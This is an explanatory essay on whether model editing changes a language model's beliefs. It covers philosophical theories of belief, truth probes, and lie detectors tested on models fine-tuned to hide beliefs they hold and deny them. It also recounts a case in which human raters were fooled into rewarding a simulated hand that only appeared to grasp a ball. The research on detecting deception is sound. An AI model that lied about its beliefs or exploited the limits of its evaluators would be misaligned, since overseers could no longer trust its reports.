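# Do language models have beliefs that editing could change? The standards philosophers have proposed

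## What model editing does, and why a changed answer may not be a changed belief

Model editing changes a trained language model so that it treats a chosen factual claim as true. Developers want to do this because facts go out of date, models pick up errors and private information from their training text, and retraining a large model to fix one mistake is expensive. Researchers who build editing methods often describe the result as a change in what the model believes. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021) refers to "updating" a model's beliefs, and other work treats editing as a form of belief revision, the philosophical problem of how a rational agent should respond to new information. Whether that description is accurate depends on what a belief is and whether a language model can have one, and philosophers disagree about both.

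An ordinary language model completes "The Space Needle is in" with "Seattle", the city where this observation tower stands. After a small edit, the model completes it with "London". *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to show that a typical edit request contains an input and a desired output, but no information about who vouches for the claim or why. The edit clearly changes the model's output, but it is much less clear that the model now believes the tower is in London.

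### Ways to get the answer "London"

A language model is a network of simple numerical operations that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same whatever text the model processes. Its activations are temporary values it computes while processing a particular text. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, the philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) look for a model's mental representations among its activations and treat the weights as the more permanent store of what it has learned. If they are right, editing the weights can change a belief only indirectly, by changing the activations the model computes when it processes later texts.

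Training has two stages. In pre-training, an algorithm goes through text that often runs to trillions of words, repeatedly adjusting the model's weights slightly to give the token that actually came next a higher probability. The resulting pre-trained model continues text well but cannot reliably hold a conversation or follow instructions (Millière and Buckner, 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). Fine-tuning then adjusts the weights further, using example conversations and answers that people have ranked, to make helpful and honest replies more likely.

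The easiest way to get the answer "London" is to put the claim in the prompt, the text that the user supplies. If a user writes that the Space Needle is now in London and then asks where it is, the model may well answer "London". This doesn't change the model's weights, so it will still answer "Seattle" in a new conversation.

Most of what researchers call model editing changes the weights for one fact at a time. The editor writes the fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, here (Space Needle, location, London), turns it into a prompt, and adjusts the weights until the output for that prompt switches from the old object to the new one. Plain fine-tuning on the single pair can do it. Other methods calculate the adjustment. In KnowledgeEditor, a method that Hase and colleagues extended in their 2021 paper, a second network proposes the change:

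θ* = θ + g(x, ŷ, y*, θ)

Here θ stands for the current weights and θ* for the edited ones. The input x is "The Space Needle is in", the current output ŷ is "Seattle", and the desired output y* is "London". The second network, g, is trained to make edits that hold across paraphrases and leave other answers unchanged.

Synthetic document fine-tuning is less direct. Developers have a language model write many documents that presuppose the claim, and then train the target model on them. If the claim is that the Space Needle is in London, the documents might include a guidebook page on the London skyline, a complaint about queues at the lift, and a local news item about repainting the tower.

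Researchers can also alter a model's activations during a single run, which leaves the weights unchanged, so the effect ends with the run. They do this mostly to find out what the model's internal states do. The standard case is Othello-GPT, a model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. As Millière and Buckner recount, experimenters found internal states that corresponded to the squares of the board. When they "flipped" one square in the activations, the model's next move changed to one that would be legal on the altered board. A prompt also changes activations, but only by changing the text the model reads, whereas the experimenters overwrote the activations directly and kept the text the same.

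### Why the new answer is weak evidence

An encyclopedia contains a great deal of information but has no beliefs. In *Talking about Large Language Models* (2024), Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, writes that it is fine to say a language model "encodes" or "contains" knowledge in the sense that an encyclopedia does, but that saying Wikipedia "knew" where Burundi is would be a figure of speech. If a vandal changed "Seattle" to "London" in an online encyclopedia's entry for the Space Needle, every reader who looked it up would get a new answer, but no belief would have changed except perhaps the readers'. The same may be true when editing changes a model's answer.

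Hase and colleagues were aware of the difference in 2021. They wrote about the beliefs *of* a model, where earlier editing papers had written about the knowledge *in* one, and defended the choice with an argument from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett argued that one can call a raccoon's inner state a "registration" or a "data-structure", but anyone who predicts the animal's behaviour from that state will reason exactly as if it were a belief. This defence is respectable, but it also sets a stricter standard for using the word, since treating a model's state as a belief has to predict its behaviour on much more than one sentence.

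Specialists disagree about how far models resemble the encyclopedia. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, October 2024) reports a survey of about 100 professional philosophers and computer scientists. When asked whether language models know things now, 11% of the philosophers said yes and 54% said no, while 34% of the computer scientists said yes and 31% said no. Both groups were more likely to say yes when asked whether such models could know things in theory. Among the philosophers, 24% said yes and 33% said no, and among the computer scientists, 55% said yes and 21% said no.

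These figures are only loosely related to belief. Four of the five definitions of knowledge that Fierro and colleagues examined treat belief as one of several components, so a respondent could deny that models know anything and still think they have beliefs. On most of these definitions, a person can also know only what is true, so nobody can know that the Space Needle is in London, though someone could believe it.

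### What three theories of belief would require of the edit

Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to behave as a believer would across many actual and possible circumstances. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses Robert Stalnaker's version, in which believing a claim means being disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if the claim and one's other beliefs were true. One completed sentence is a very small sample of those dispositions. If its belief has changed, the edited model should also send a tourist to England, quote the entrance fee in pounds and put the tower in the right time zone, and its answers about the Eiffel Tower's location should stay the same.

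Models whose answers look fine individually but contradict one another are easy to find. Fierro and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that no one had edited, whether platypuses are mammals, and it answered yes. It also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not. Editing one fact without changing related ones might produce more such contradictions, so researchers test edits on paraphrases, consequences of the new claim and unrelated facts.

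Dispositionalism also allows an edit to succeed partly. Eric Schwitzgebel, who counts conscious experiences as well as behaviour among the relevant dispositions, treats a being with some but not all of the usual dispositions as a borderline case of a believer. One could extend this to a single belief. A model that sends tourists to London but quotes the fee in dollars would then half-believe the claim, or at least it would be unclear whether the model believes it.

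Interpretationism, which Dennett and Donald Davidson defended, is close to this. It holds that a system has the beliefs that best make sense of its behaviour as rational. To exclude thermometers, Dennett adds that talk of belief must explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artifact would. A rival explanation of the Space Needle edit is that an engineer has attached a new word to a particular string. If the model produces "London" after that string and its near variants but "Seattle" everywhere else, that explanation predicts its behaviour better. If "London" appears wherever the tower's location matters, including in tasks that never mention location, then talk of belief starts to help explain the model.

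Some interpretationists would accept a weaker standard. Millière and Buckner report that Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that people are already justified in saying that models answer questions, and that answering presupposes a whole network of beliefs and intentions. Someone who accepts this could take "London" as a sincere answer without looking for further evidence. But because the argument relies on a whole network, it gives less support to that reading when the rest of the network still points to Seattle.

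Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that, on nearly every theory they consider, language agents have beliefs. These agents are programs that wrap a language model in a written memory and a planning routine. Their main example is a simulated town in which one agent planned a Valentine's Day party and invited every resident. They say the best candidate for such an agent's belief is a sentence in its memory file. If so, the most direct way to change what the agent believes about the Space Needle would seem to be to rewrite a line of that file. Editing the model's weights could leave the agent with "Seattle" in its memory and "London" in the network that reads it. Their argument therefore lends little support to the claim that a weight edit on a language model alone changes a belief.

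Representationalists hold that a belief is an internal state with the right content and the right role in producing what the system does. Goldstein and Levinstein draw five conditions from the literature on mental representation: the state carries information about the world, it causes behaviour, it takes part in recognisable reasoning, its structure mirrors the structure of what it represents, and some process of selection produced it. They argue that language models meet all five. They don't conclude that the models have beliefs, because belief also requires stable dispositions to act, and they find the evidence for those suggestive but inconclusive.

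A false edit is a problem for the condition about information, because no state can carry the information that the Space Needle is in London when it isn't there. Theories of representation explain error in terms of function. A state misrepresents when its function is to track some feature and it has the wrong value. Millière and Buckner describe how one could test for this with grammatical number. When a model wrongly gives a singular subject a plural verb, researchers check whether the internal state reads "plural", then push it towards "singular" and see whether the model corrects the verb. Something similar could be tried on the edited model. If it has a state that normally tracks where buildings are, and the edit has set that state to London, then pushing it back to Seattle should correct the fares and the directions along with the original sentence. If the edit has merely built a shortcut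 from one phrase to one word, the test will find no such state. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out four requirements for a belief-like state of this kind, while Thomas Hofweber and his colleagues emphasize truth as the standard a belief is held to.

### Can a system trained to predict text believe anything?

Editing can't change a language model's beliefs if language models aren't the kind of thing that can have them. Emily Bender and colleagues argued in 2021, in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, that a language model stitches together linguistic forms according to how they combine in its training data, without reference to meaning and without any model of the world. Shanahan similarly argues that the bare-bones model, his term for the network without the chatbot around it, only predicts sequences. Knowing that the word "Burundi"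 is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs, he writes, from knowing that Burundi is to the south of Rwanda. On this view, the Space Needle edit changed which word is likely to come next, but the model never had a belief about the tower.

Shanahan has since softened how this sounds. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (November 2024), he says that he never meant "really" and "just" as metaphysics. He is concerned with when the word "belief" is apt, and he thinks it becomes more apt as a system gains vision, tools and a body, because we ordinarily use the word for creatures that can go and look. A simple chatbot cannot walk over to a pot to see whether it is full, or go and check on a tower.

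Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, reply that the argument from prediction confuses a goal with the means of reaching it. A model's output is a guess about the next token, but the machinery behind the guess may still be sensitive to truth, because keeping track of what is true may be a good way to guess well. Similarly, an investor who cares only about profit still needs beliefs about which firms will do well. They also compare the model to evolved animals. Natural selection rewards reproduction rather than accuracy as such, but it favours accuracy where that helps animals survive. They cite W. V. Quine's remark that creatures which persistently draw the wrong inductive conclusions tend to die before they reproduce. A network trained to predict guidebooks, timetables and news reports might likewise do better by tracking where the Space Needle is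 than by memorising each sentence about it.

This seems right to me in substance as a reply to the claim that such a system *cannot* have beliefs. Millière and Buckner call the same inference the "redescription fallacy".

It leaves out fine-tuning, which trains models for more than prediction, and it wrongly treats a system's training objective as a full description of what the system does. Shanahan had also argued that a believer must be able to update its beliefs in light of evidence. Levinstein and Herrmann reject this requirement in a note to the published version of their paper, *Still no lie detector for language models* (2024). They add that models could meet it anyway, either lastingly through training or temporarily through information in a prompt.

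The reply shows that models could have beliefs, not that they do, as Levinstein and Herrmann acknowledge. Biologists and philosophers have modelled environments in which selection favours misperception, and others in which it favours having no beliefs at all. Only empirical work can establish whether text prediction resembles these. Much of the text is also fiction, where accurate prediction depends on tracking the story. In Shanahan's example, a model completes a sentence about Frodo Baggins with "the Shire". Levinstein and Herrmann also leave open whether the internal variables that a model uses for prediction amount to a model of the world, or can even be true or false.

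The argument from usefulness concerns pre-training, where one accurate representation can improve predictions across thousands of different sentences. It applies less well to a single-fact edit. The edit trains the model to produce "London" after one string, and a shortcut can do that as well as a revised belief would. Hase and colleagues list this among their open problems. They see no obvious reason why a little fine-tuning on input-output pairs should engage whatever process of belief revision a model may have learned. Synthetic document fine-tuning comes closer to the conditions of the original argument, since representing a tower as being in London would help the model predict a large and varied set of documents that place it there.

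## Levinstein and Herrmann: finding a belief inside the model

A shortcut and a revised belief can both produce the word "London", so Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann propose looking at the model's activations as well as its answers. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, which first appeared in 2023 and later in *Philosophical Studies*, they explain why asking the model isn't enough. Models make things up, and a model asked about its own beliefs probably doesn't inspect any internal record of them, since it only has to produce a reasonable reply. Anything in the prompt can also affect the answer, so no wording of the question avoids this problem. Levinstein and Herrmann assume for the sake of argument that models have beliefs, and ask whether existing tools can find them.

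### Two probes that picked up something other than truth

The tools are probes, small classifiers separate from the language model. Researchers run a sentence such as "The earth is round" through the model and record the activations for its last word at one of the model's dozens of layers, or successive stages of computation. They give the probe only those numbers. They use the last word because the activations at each word can reflect only that word and the ones before it, so only those at "round" can reflect the whole sentence. If the probe can separate true sentences from false ones, the activations must contain something that correlates with truth.

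Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell (2023) trained probes on 6,084 sentences labelled true or false, covering animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions. They trained on five subjects and tested on the sixth, to check that the probe had found something that applied across subjects. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the method on LLaMA 30b, a Meta model with 60 layers, and added 10,000 sentences about capital cities. At first they too got good results, with accuracy between 69% and 97% depending on the subject and the layer.

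The sentences were nearly all affirmative, so they then tested the probes on negations such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy on scientific facts fell from 81–83% to 37–41%, which is worse than guessing. When they retrained the probes on all the original sentences plus 550 labelled negations about companies, accuracy on the negated science sentences rose only to 53–60%. In a later paper they summarise this as a fall from over 80% to 40–60%. A probe unaffected by the word "not" would have scored below 20%, so the word presumably had some effect on these probes, but far too little.

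Collin Burns and colleagues (2022) did without labels. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, uses pairs made of a sentence x⁺ ("The earth is flat") and its negation x⁻ ("The earth is not flat"), and trains a probe p to give each pair probabilities that fit together. Training minimises a loss with two terms, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = (1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + (min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)})²

The left-hand term penalises pairs whose probabilities don't add up to 1. A probe could avoid that penalty by giving 0.5 to everything, so the other term penalises the smaller probability in each pair for being above 0. This second penalty is 0.25 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, 0.16 for 0.6 and 0.4, and almost nothing for 0.99 and 0.01. Training therefore pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1 however confident the model is, so they can't serve as the model's credences.

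This formula has no term for truth. Burns and colleagues often reported accuracy above 80%, but on LLaMA 30b Levinstein and Herrmann got 50–57%, where 50% is the lowest possible score, even though the loss was close to zero. At two of the three layers they tested, the probe gave affirmative sentences an average of 0.97 or 0.99 and negated ones 0.04 or 0.01, whether or not they were true. Burns and colleagues had rescaled the activations to hide which sentences contained a negation, but this failed here. In the published version, Levinstein and Herrmann add that simpler, linear probes could not separate the two groups after rescaling, but still reached a low loss by finding other patterns unrelated to truth.

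These experiments used one early model and only its last few layers, and later researchers have done better. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier by Lennart Bürger and colleagues that used a middle layer of the small model Llama-3-8B and reached 94% accuracy on unambiguous truths and lies. Levinstein and Herrmann had expected more varied training sentences to produce better probes. Their main objection is about what any such probe has found.

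A classifier trained only on pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand may learn to recognise grass and sand instead of the animals. Researchers can fix this by adding pictures of cows on sand, but the equivalent fix is hard for truth. They can label only sentences whose truth is settled, and those sentences also tend to be in textbooks, widely believed and easy to look up. A probe that responded to "true and easily verified online" would get nearly the same scores as one that responded to truth. Contested sentences would separate the two properties, but nobody can label them reliably.

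Dropping the labels doesn't help either, because rival properties can be just as consistent as truth. For any sentence x and any property P, such as being commonly believed,

Pr(x and P(x)) + Pr(not-x or not-P(x)) = 1

so a probe could track "true and commonly believed" and still satisfy the consistency term perfectly. This matters for editing. An edit might change a model's representation of what people usually say about the Space Needle and leave alone whatever the model treats as true. A probe that ran the two together couldn't show which had changed.

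Even a probe that did predict truth might not measure belief. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a forecaster who does well by reversing an uncle's stock tips, which are always wrong. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but the uncle doesn't believe them or use them when he buys stocks. Whether a probe measures belief therefore also depends on how the model itself uses the information.

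### Four requirements, applied to the Space Needle

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein turn these failures into requirements. They look for a mechanism by which a model tags a sentence as true or false, or with some level of confidence, and uses the tag to work out what to output. Such a representation should have accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. All four come in degrees, and the better a representation meets them, the more helpful it is to call it belief-like. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many theories of belief require no internal representation, but they argue that their account suits language models, whose internal workings researchers can inspect and alter far more easily than a person's.

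Accuracy matters because beliefs should help explain why a model performs well, and true beliefs do this better than false ones. Researchers would check whether the probe's readings are mostly right on questions where they know the answer and the model should too. For credences, they would use a strictly proper scoring rule, a formula that gives a forecaster the best expected score only if it reports its real credence. Herrmann and Levinstein compare the requirement to Davidson's principle of charity. Someone interpreting an unknown language starts by assuming that its speakers are right about whether it is raining, but makes no such assumption about monetary policy.

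Accuracy is therefore a requirement on the representation as a whole, over settled questions, and an individual belief can be false. The edited model would pass if a probe still classified statements about Paris, penguins and atomic numbers correctly while marking "The Space Needle is in London" as true. This seems right, since a standard that ruled out false beliefs would make it impossible by definition to implant one. The requirement could become a problem if developers implanted many falsehoods. Herrmann and Levinstein note that a model trained on specially curated or synthetic text might have very inaccurate beliefs, and that it may be better to ask whether such a model's beliefs are reasonable given its training text. They otherwise reject that test as too hard to apply. Accuracy alone can't identify belief because other properties coincide with truth on any usable set of sentences,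 as Azaria and Mitchell's probes showed.

A representation is coherent if its verdicts are logically consistent, or obey the rules of probability, and don't change when a sentence is reworded. It must also cover sentences built from others with words like "and" and "not". Standard theories of rational belief assume this much, and a good measurement doesn't change with the phrasing. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way contains an even number of stars, but a model's credences in "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. In the edited model, the probe should mark "The Space Needle is not in London" as false and "The Space Needle is in London and Paris is in France" as true. It should also mark "The Space Needle is in Seattle" as false, provided the model still treats the two cities as different places.

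Burns and colleagues' method shows why coherence alone is too weak. Herrmann and Levinstein list properties other than truth that the method might find. One is being true in some other possible world, which is exactly as coherent as being true in this one. A model that had only learned to keep up a story about a Space Needle in London could be perfectly coherent about it.

Uniformity means that the same decoding method works across subjects. If a model represents truth about cities with one pattern of activations and truth about plants with another, a probe trained on cities won't reveal what the model believes about plants. Herrmann and Levinstein want uniformity mainly for practical reasons, since they hope to read a model's beliefs on questions that nobody can yet answer. Better tools might find a common pattern in representations that now look piecemeal. They mention some weak evidence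 against uniformity from Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark (2023), who found that the pattern for truth seemed to differ even between affirmative and negated sentences about cities.

After the Space Needle edit, a probe trained on sentences about animals, elements and companies should classify the London claim as true, even if its training included no sentences about the tower. If only a probe trained on edited sentences can detect the change, the edit has probably stored the claim in a different format from the model's other claims. A uniform representation could still track the wrong property, such as whether a sentence is commonly believed, because that property also applies to sentences on every subject.

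The uncle example calls for the requirement of use, which means that the model has to rely on the representation in producing its output. Researchers can test this by changing the representation and observing the effect. Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether statements such as "Paris is in France" were true, moved its activations from the apparent "true" side to the "false" side, and measured the effect on its answer. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a harder test in which the model isn't asked about truth. It has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple for a walk in the rain, and picks the umbrella. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and it then picks the newspaper, that suggests it was using the belief.

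For the Space Needle edit, the test is again to push the London state back and check whether the fares and directions improve. The result is hard to interpret because what a model does with a belief also depends on its aims. An honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with true beliefs, but they would behave differently. Use is also not enough without the other requirements, since models use their representations of grammatical number, and those aren't beliefs.

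Herrmann and Levinstein decline to make stability over time a requirement, at least where a model's weights change. People's beliefs mostly persist from day to day, and on the standard Bayesian view someone who learns E should replace each old credence P(A) with P(A | E). But philosophers disagree more about requirements across time than about requirements at a single time, and methods for comparing a model's beliefs at two times hardly exist. Most users also interact with models whose weights are fixed. Herrmann and Levinstein are more open to requiring some stability within one conversation.

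On this view, an edited model believes the London claim if its representation of the claim meets all four requirements well enough, even if the edit was abrupt or came with no evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein don't draw this conclusion themselves, and their paper tests no weight edits.

### What newer probes show

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four requirements with linear probes. Large models did well on accuracy. Pushing activations along the probes' directions reliably changed later behaviour, which is evidence of use. Training on varied data gave directions that held across subjects, but coherence was only moderate. The results were especially encouraging for individual attention heads, the components that move information from earlier words to later ones.

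This evidence is much more favorable to the view that models have beliefs than the 2023 experiments were. It also suggests that a fair test of an edited model would compare the implanted claim with ordinary facts. If the model's representation of ordinary facts is only moderately coherent, an implanted claim shouldn't have to be perfectly coherent to count as a belief.

Probes may still be detecting a property that usually accompanies truth rather than truth itself, however. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes on cases that separate truth from such properties, and each probe failed at least one test. In one test, the model had to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The researchers compared the probes' scores for "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows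 it. On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes tended to give higher truth scores to the wrong answers that followed the instruction, and the exception gave reversed results on other tests. Steering can't rule out this kind of error by itself, because pushing a model along a direction for obedience would also change its behaviour.

In another test, the researchers filled the prompt with wrongly answered examples, so that a wrong answer became more probable than the right one. Several probes then scored between 0.40 and 0.64, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This matters for editing because an edit is designed to make "London" more probable. A probe that tracks probability will therefore tend to mark the London sentence as true after any successful edit, whether or not the model's belief has changed.

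Von Klinski and colleagues also built a better probe by adding training examples in which the instructions demand a false answer, so that a true answer disobeys them. The new probe passed all three of their tests for rival properties, as they had designed it to, and scored about 0.98 at detecting falsehoods in the answers of models role-playing characters such as flat-earthers and medieval physicians. They expect that other confusions remain. On the newer Gemma 4, one earlier probe passed the same three tests almost perfectly but scored 0.17 on role-play when true and false answers followed the same character prompt.

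Fine-tuning can also make it unclear what a model believes. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, point out that a model fine-tuned to say the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It may have come to believe the claim, or it may have learned the reply as a reflex. To get clearer cases, they trained 13 models whose hidden beliefs show up in their written reasoning. Some, for example, believed that the user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. The researchers checked whether such beliefs carried over to new tasks, such as translating a sentence into French, where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. The gender models acted on the trained belief in 60% of cases when built on one base model and 78% when built on a newer one.

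Detectors that did well on models *told* to lie did badly on these. Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest answers. It fell from 85% to 52% for one activation probe and from 81% to 65% for another, even though the researchers had retrained the probes on each model. A third detector, which uses the model's answers to unrelated questions, fell from 85% to 50%, which is chance. Another language model that read the written reasoning reached 82%, but partly because the researchers had selected cases where the reasoning revealed the belief.

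The better of the two probes still reached 85% when a prompt, rather than training, produced the gender behaviour, so fine-tuning may have caused its decline. If so, failing to find a belief in an edited model with a probe is weak evidence that there is none. Cooney and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers can't check a detector against real beliefs unless they already have some other way of finding them.

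### Is a model's behaviour still too limited?

Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model partly because they think its behaviour reveals too little. They wrote in 2024 that language models don't plan over long periods, have no bodies and only output probabilities for tokens. Economists can measure a person's credences by offering bets, but a model can't collect its winnings, and money may be no incentive for it.

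Much of this is now out of date, because models work as agents that plan, use tools and change course over many steps. To build their role-play questions, von Klinski and colleagues used the Anthropic model Claude Opus 4.8 in a loop that wrote questions, tested them and revised those that failed. The loop ran until it had 100 usable questions for a character or had gone ten rounds without improvement. An agent like this makes many choices that an observer can check against a proposed belief. For example, if a model has been edited to place the Space Needle in a different city, an observer can check which city it books a flight to when planning a visit.

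There is now also direct evidence that behaviour can reveal something like a credence. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting social science experiments. For each case they asked 16 questions, some about probabilities and others about decisions, including hypothetical bets. They then supposed that a single number z between 0 and 1, the degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers. For a yes-or-no decision a, they assumed

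logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β · logit(z), with β > 0

where logit(p) is log(p/(1 − p)), and α and β are fitted separately for each question. A stronger belief thus always makes the corresponding choice more likely. They estimated z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others.

For highly capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80–95% of the time and explained 60–90% of the variation in the answers. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models, whose choices often changed when the same decision was presented as a bet. For the best models, the answer to a single direct question about probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Asking a model directly is therefore more informative than the 2023 paper suggested, at least on questions where the model has no incentive to mislead.

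The premise that behaviour is too limited therefore no longer holds in general. This weakens the case for making an internal representation a condition of belief, though such a representation is still useful evidence. Smolin and Wilder studied only one-off decisions, and they take no position on whether belief needs a particular kind of internal state. Their method also can't distinguish a belief from a role the model plays consistently. A model told to be a flat-earther might give answers that fit a single number very well. The complaint that every prompt is part of the conversation also still applies to their method.

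Smolin and Wilder also found that beliefs can shift while a model reasons. They had two models write several separate lines of reasoning about the same case, and asked for a probability several times after each. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which line of reasoning came before. An edited model might answer "London" straight away but "Seattle" after thinking about the 1962 World's Fair, for which the Space Needle was built. Tests of an edit should therefore include answers given after extended reasoning.

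## Hofweber and colleagues: belief, credence and what an edit leaves undone

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* that a belief is a state that is supposed to be true. On this view, a state inside a model could meet all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements and still be the wrong kind of state to be a belief. Thomas Hofweber is a philosopher at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, and his co-authors, who include Peter Hase, are computer scientists. They ask whether norms of rationality apply to language models at all. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because she violates a norm that applies to her, whereas a toaster is only *arational* because no such norm applies to it.

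### A state that is supposed to be true

Hofweber and colleagues reject a quick argument that language models have beliefs. The argument is that models seem to know that Paris is the capital of France, and whoever knows something believes it. Hofweber and colleagues object that encyclopedias and tracks in the snow can inform people without knowing anything.

Hofweber and colleagues grant, at least for the sake of argument, that a model's internal states represent the world, but they question what kind of representation these states are. If I am not the head chef at a French restaurant, I can imagine that I am without making a mistake, but believing it would be a mistake even if it made me more confident in the kitchen. Philosophers often summarise this by saying that belief aims at truth.

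A purely pre-trained model's internal states serve only to help it predict its training text. A state works correctly if it leads to the right probabilities, whether or not what it represents is true. Since truth isn't the standard for any of these states, none of them is a belief. This holds even if the model builds a picture of the world, because if a simpler but inaccurate picture made the text easier to predict, a model that used it would be working correctly.

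Hofweber and colleagues think further training can change what a model's internal states are for. When human ratings reward truthfulness, fine-tuning selects these states partly for their contribution to true answers. Giving a model a camera could have a similar effect, if the function of perception is to show things as they are. So could pre-training on text that developers chose because it was true. Text that merely happened to be true would not be enough, since the question is what the states are supposed to do. They conclude that models of these kinds "might well have beliefs". The chatbots most people use have been fine-tuned this way, so the argument excludes fewer systems than it first appears to.

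For Levinstein and Herrmann, tracking the truth as a means to good prediction can be enough for belief. Hofweber and colleagues hold that the standard for such a state is still usefulness, even if the state is useful because it is true. On their view, editing a purely pre-trained model therefore changes no belief, however well the new claim fits with the rest of the model's output. On Levinstein and Herrmann's view, whether the edit changes a belief depends on how the edited state works.

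On the Hofweber view, belief also depends on history in an odd way. Suppose two developers train models on the same true text, but one chose it because it was true and the other came across it by luck. The two models could have identical weights and give identical answers, so no probe or behavioural test could tell them apart. Yet only the first developer's model would have states with the function of being true.

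Evolution is a harder problem for the view. Hofweber and colleagues are willing to assume that perception has the function of being accurate, although natural selection favoured accuracy only as a means to reproduction. If accuracy can become the function of perception by serving another end, it isn't clear why truth couldn't become the function of a pre-trained model's states in the same way. This looks like the weakest step in their case against attributing beliefs to pre-trained models.

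Hofweber and colleagues themselves raise another objection, that human raters can only reward what they *take* to be true. Amodei and colleagues described a case in 2017 in which an AI was supposed to grasp a ball with a simulated hand. Evaluators watching a video sometimes rewarded the AI when the hand was only in front of the ball, because they thought the hand was holding it. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes ratings as a proxy for preferences that developers can't write down exactly, and those preferences may include much besides truth.

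Hofweber and colleagues reply that people are in a similar position. A camera gives a model only how things look, and philosophers have long asked whether human perception connects us to the world or only to appearances. They don't take the reply further. It shows that a gap between signal and truth can't by itself rule out belief, or people would have no beliefs either. But it doesn't fully answer the objection, because wherever the raters are wrong, a state that tracks their opinion earns more reward than one that tracks the truth. That is very close to the reason for denying that pre-trained models have beliefs. The best response is probably to appeal to design. Developers ask raters to reward true answers, so the states are supposed to be true even when the ratings are wrong.

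### From token probabilities to a credence

A credence is a number for how strongly someone believes a claim. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, not to whole claims. Hofweber and colleagues connect these probabilities to credences with what they call the Minimal Assent Connection. For any claim p, they ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and look at the probability it assigns to "yes".

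The probability of "yes" alone would be too low, because the model might also agree by saying "yeah" or "indeed". One could force it to choose between "yes" and "no", but that means altering the prompt or the model, and Hofweber and colleagues want a definition that applies to any model as it stands. They therefore add up the probabilities of every reply that amounts to agreement, including longer ones such as "I couldn't agree more". The total is as(p). The same sum over "no", "never" and other refusals to agree gives ds(p). A model may also avoid the question, for instance by replying that an AI can't address such issues, so they leave those replies out and take the ratio:

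cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Suppose that, after an edit, a model is asked whether the Space Needle is in London. In this invented example, assenting replies have a total probability of 0.60, dissenting replies 0.20 and evasions 0.20. The model's credence, which excludes evasions, is then 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. Hofweber and colleagues suggest that counting only "yes" and "no" may come close enough for practical purposes.

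The ratio doesn't show how often the model takes a position. If assent had a probability of 0.03 and dissent 0.01, the credence would still be 0.75, even though the model would avoid the question 96% of the time. An edit that made a model evasive about the tower could therefore look like one that made it fairly confident.

Replies such as "I am quite sure that p" don't count towards either total. Hofweber and colleagues want to ask whether a model's expressions of confidence match its credence, and the comparison would be partly circular if the credence included those expressions.

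Hofweber and colleagues say that the formula covers only "revealed" belief, the kind that shows in a model's answers. If a model can lie, in the sense of asserting the opposite of what it believes, the formula will measure the lie. To say that a model is lying, we need an account of its beliefs that doesn't depend on the text it produces, and they are unsure whether there can be one. Levinstein and Herrmann try to supply one by searching inside the model's activations. Without such an account, we can't tell from a high credence after an edit whether the model has come to believe the claim or has only learned to say it.

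### Why the numbers should fit together

Now suppose the same model, when asked whether the Space Needle is *not* in London, gives a credence of 0.45. Added to its credence of 0.75 that the Space Needle is in London, this makes 1.20, when the two should add up to 1. The formula allows this because Hofweber and colleagues deliberately don't require agreement with a claim to match disagreement with its negation. They want to define credence for irrational believers too.

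To show what is wrong with this, they use an argument that the philosopher James Joyce published in 1998. It measures inaccuracy with the Brier score. For each claim, one takes the difference between the credence and the truth value, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, then squares the differences and adds them up. Lower scores are better. If the tower is in London, the model's score is

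(1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.45)² = 0.0625 + 0.2025 = 0.265

Subtracting 0.10 from each credence gives 0.65 and 0.35, which add up to 1, and this pair has a lower score wherever the tower is.

| Credences in "in London" and "not in London" | Score if it is in London | Score if it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 and 0.45 | 0.265 | 0.865 |
| 0.65 and 0.35 | 0.245 | 0.845 |

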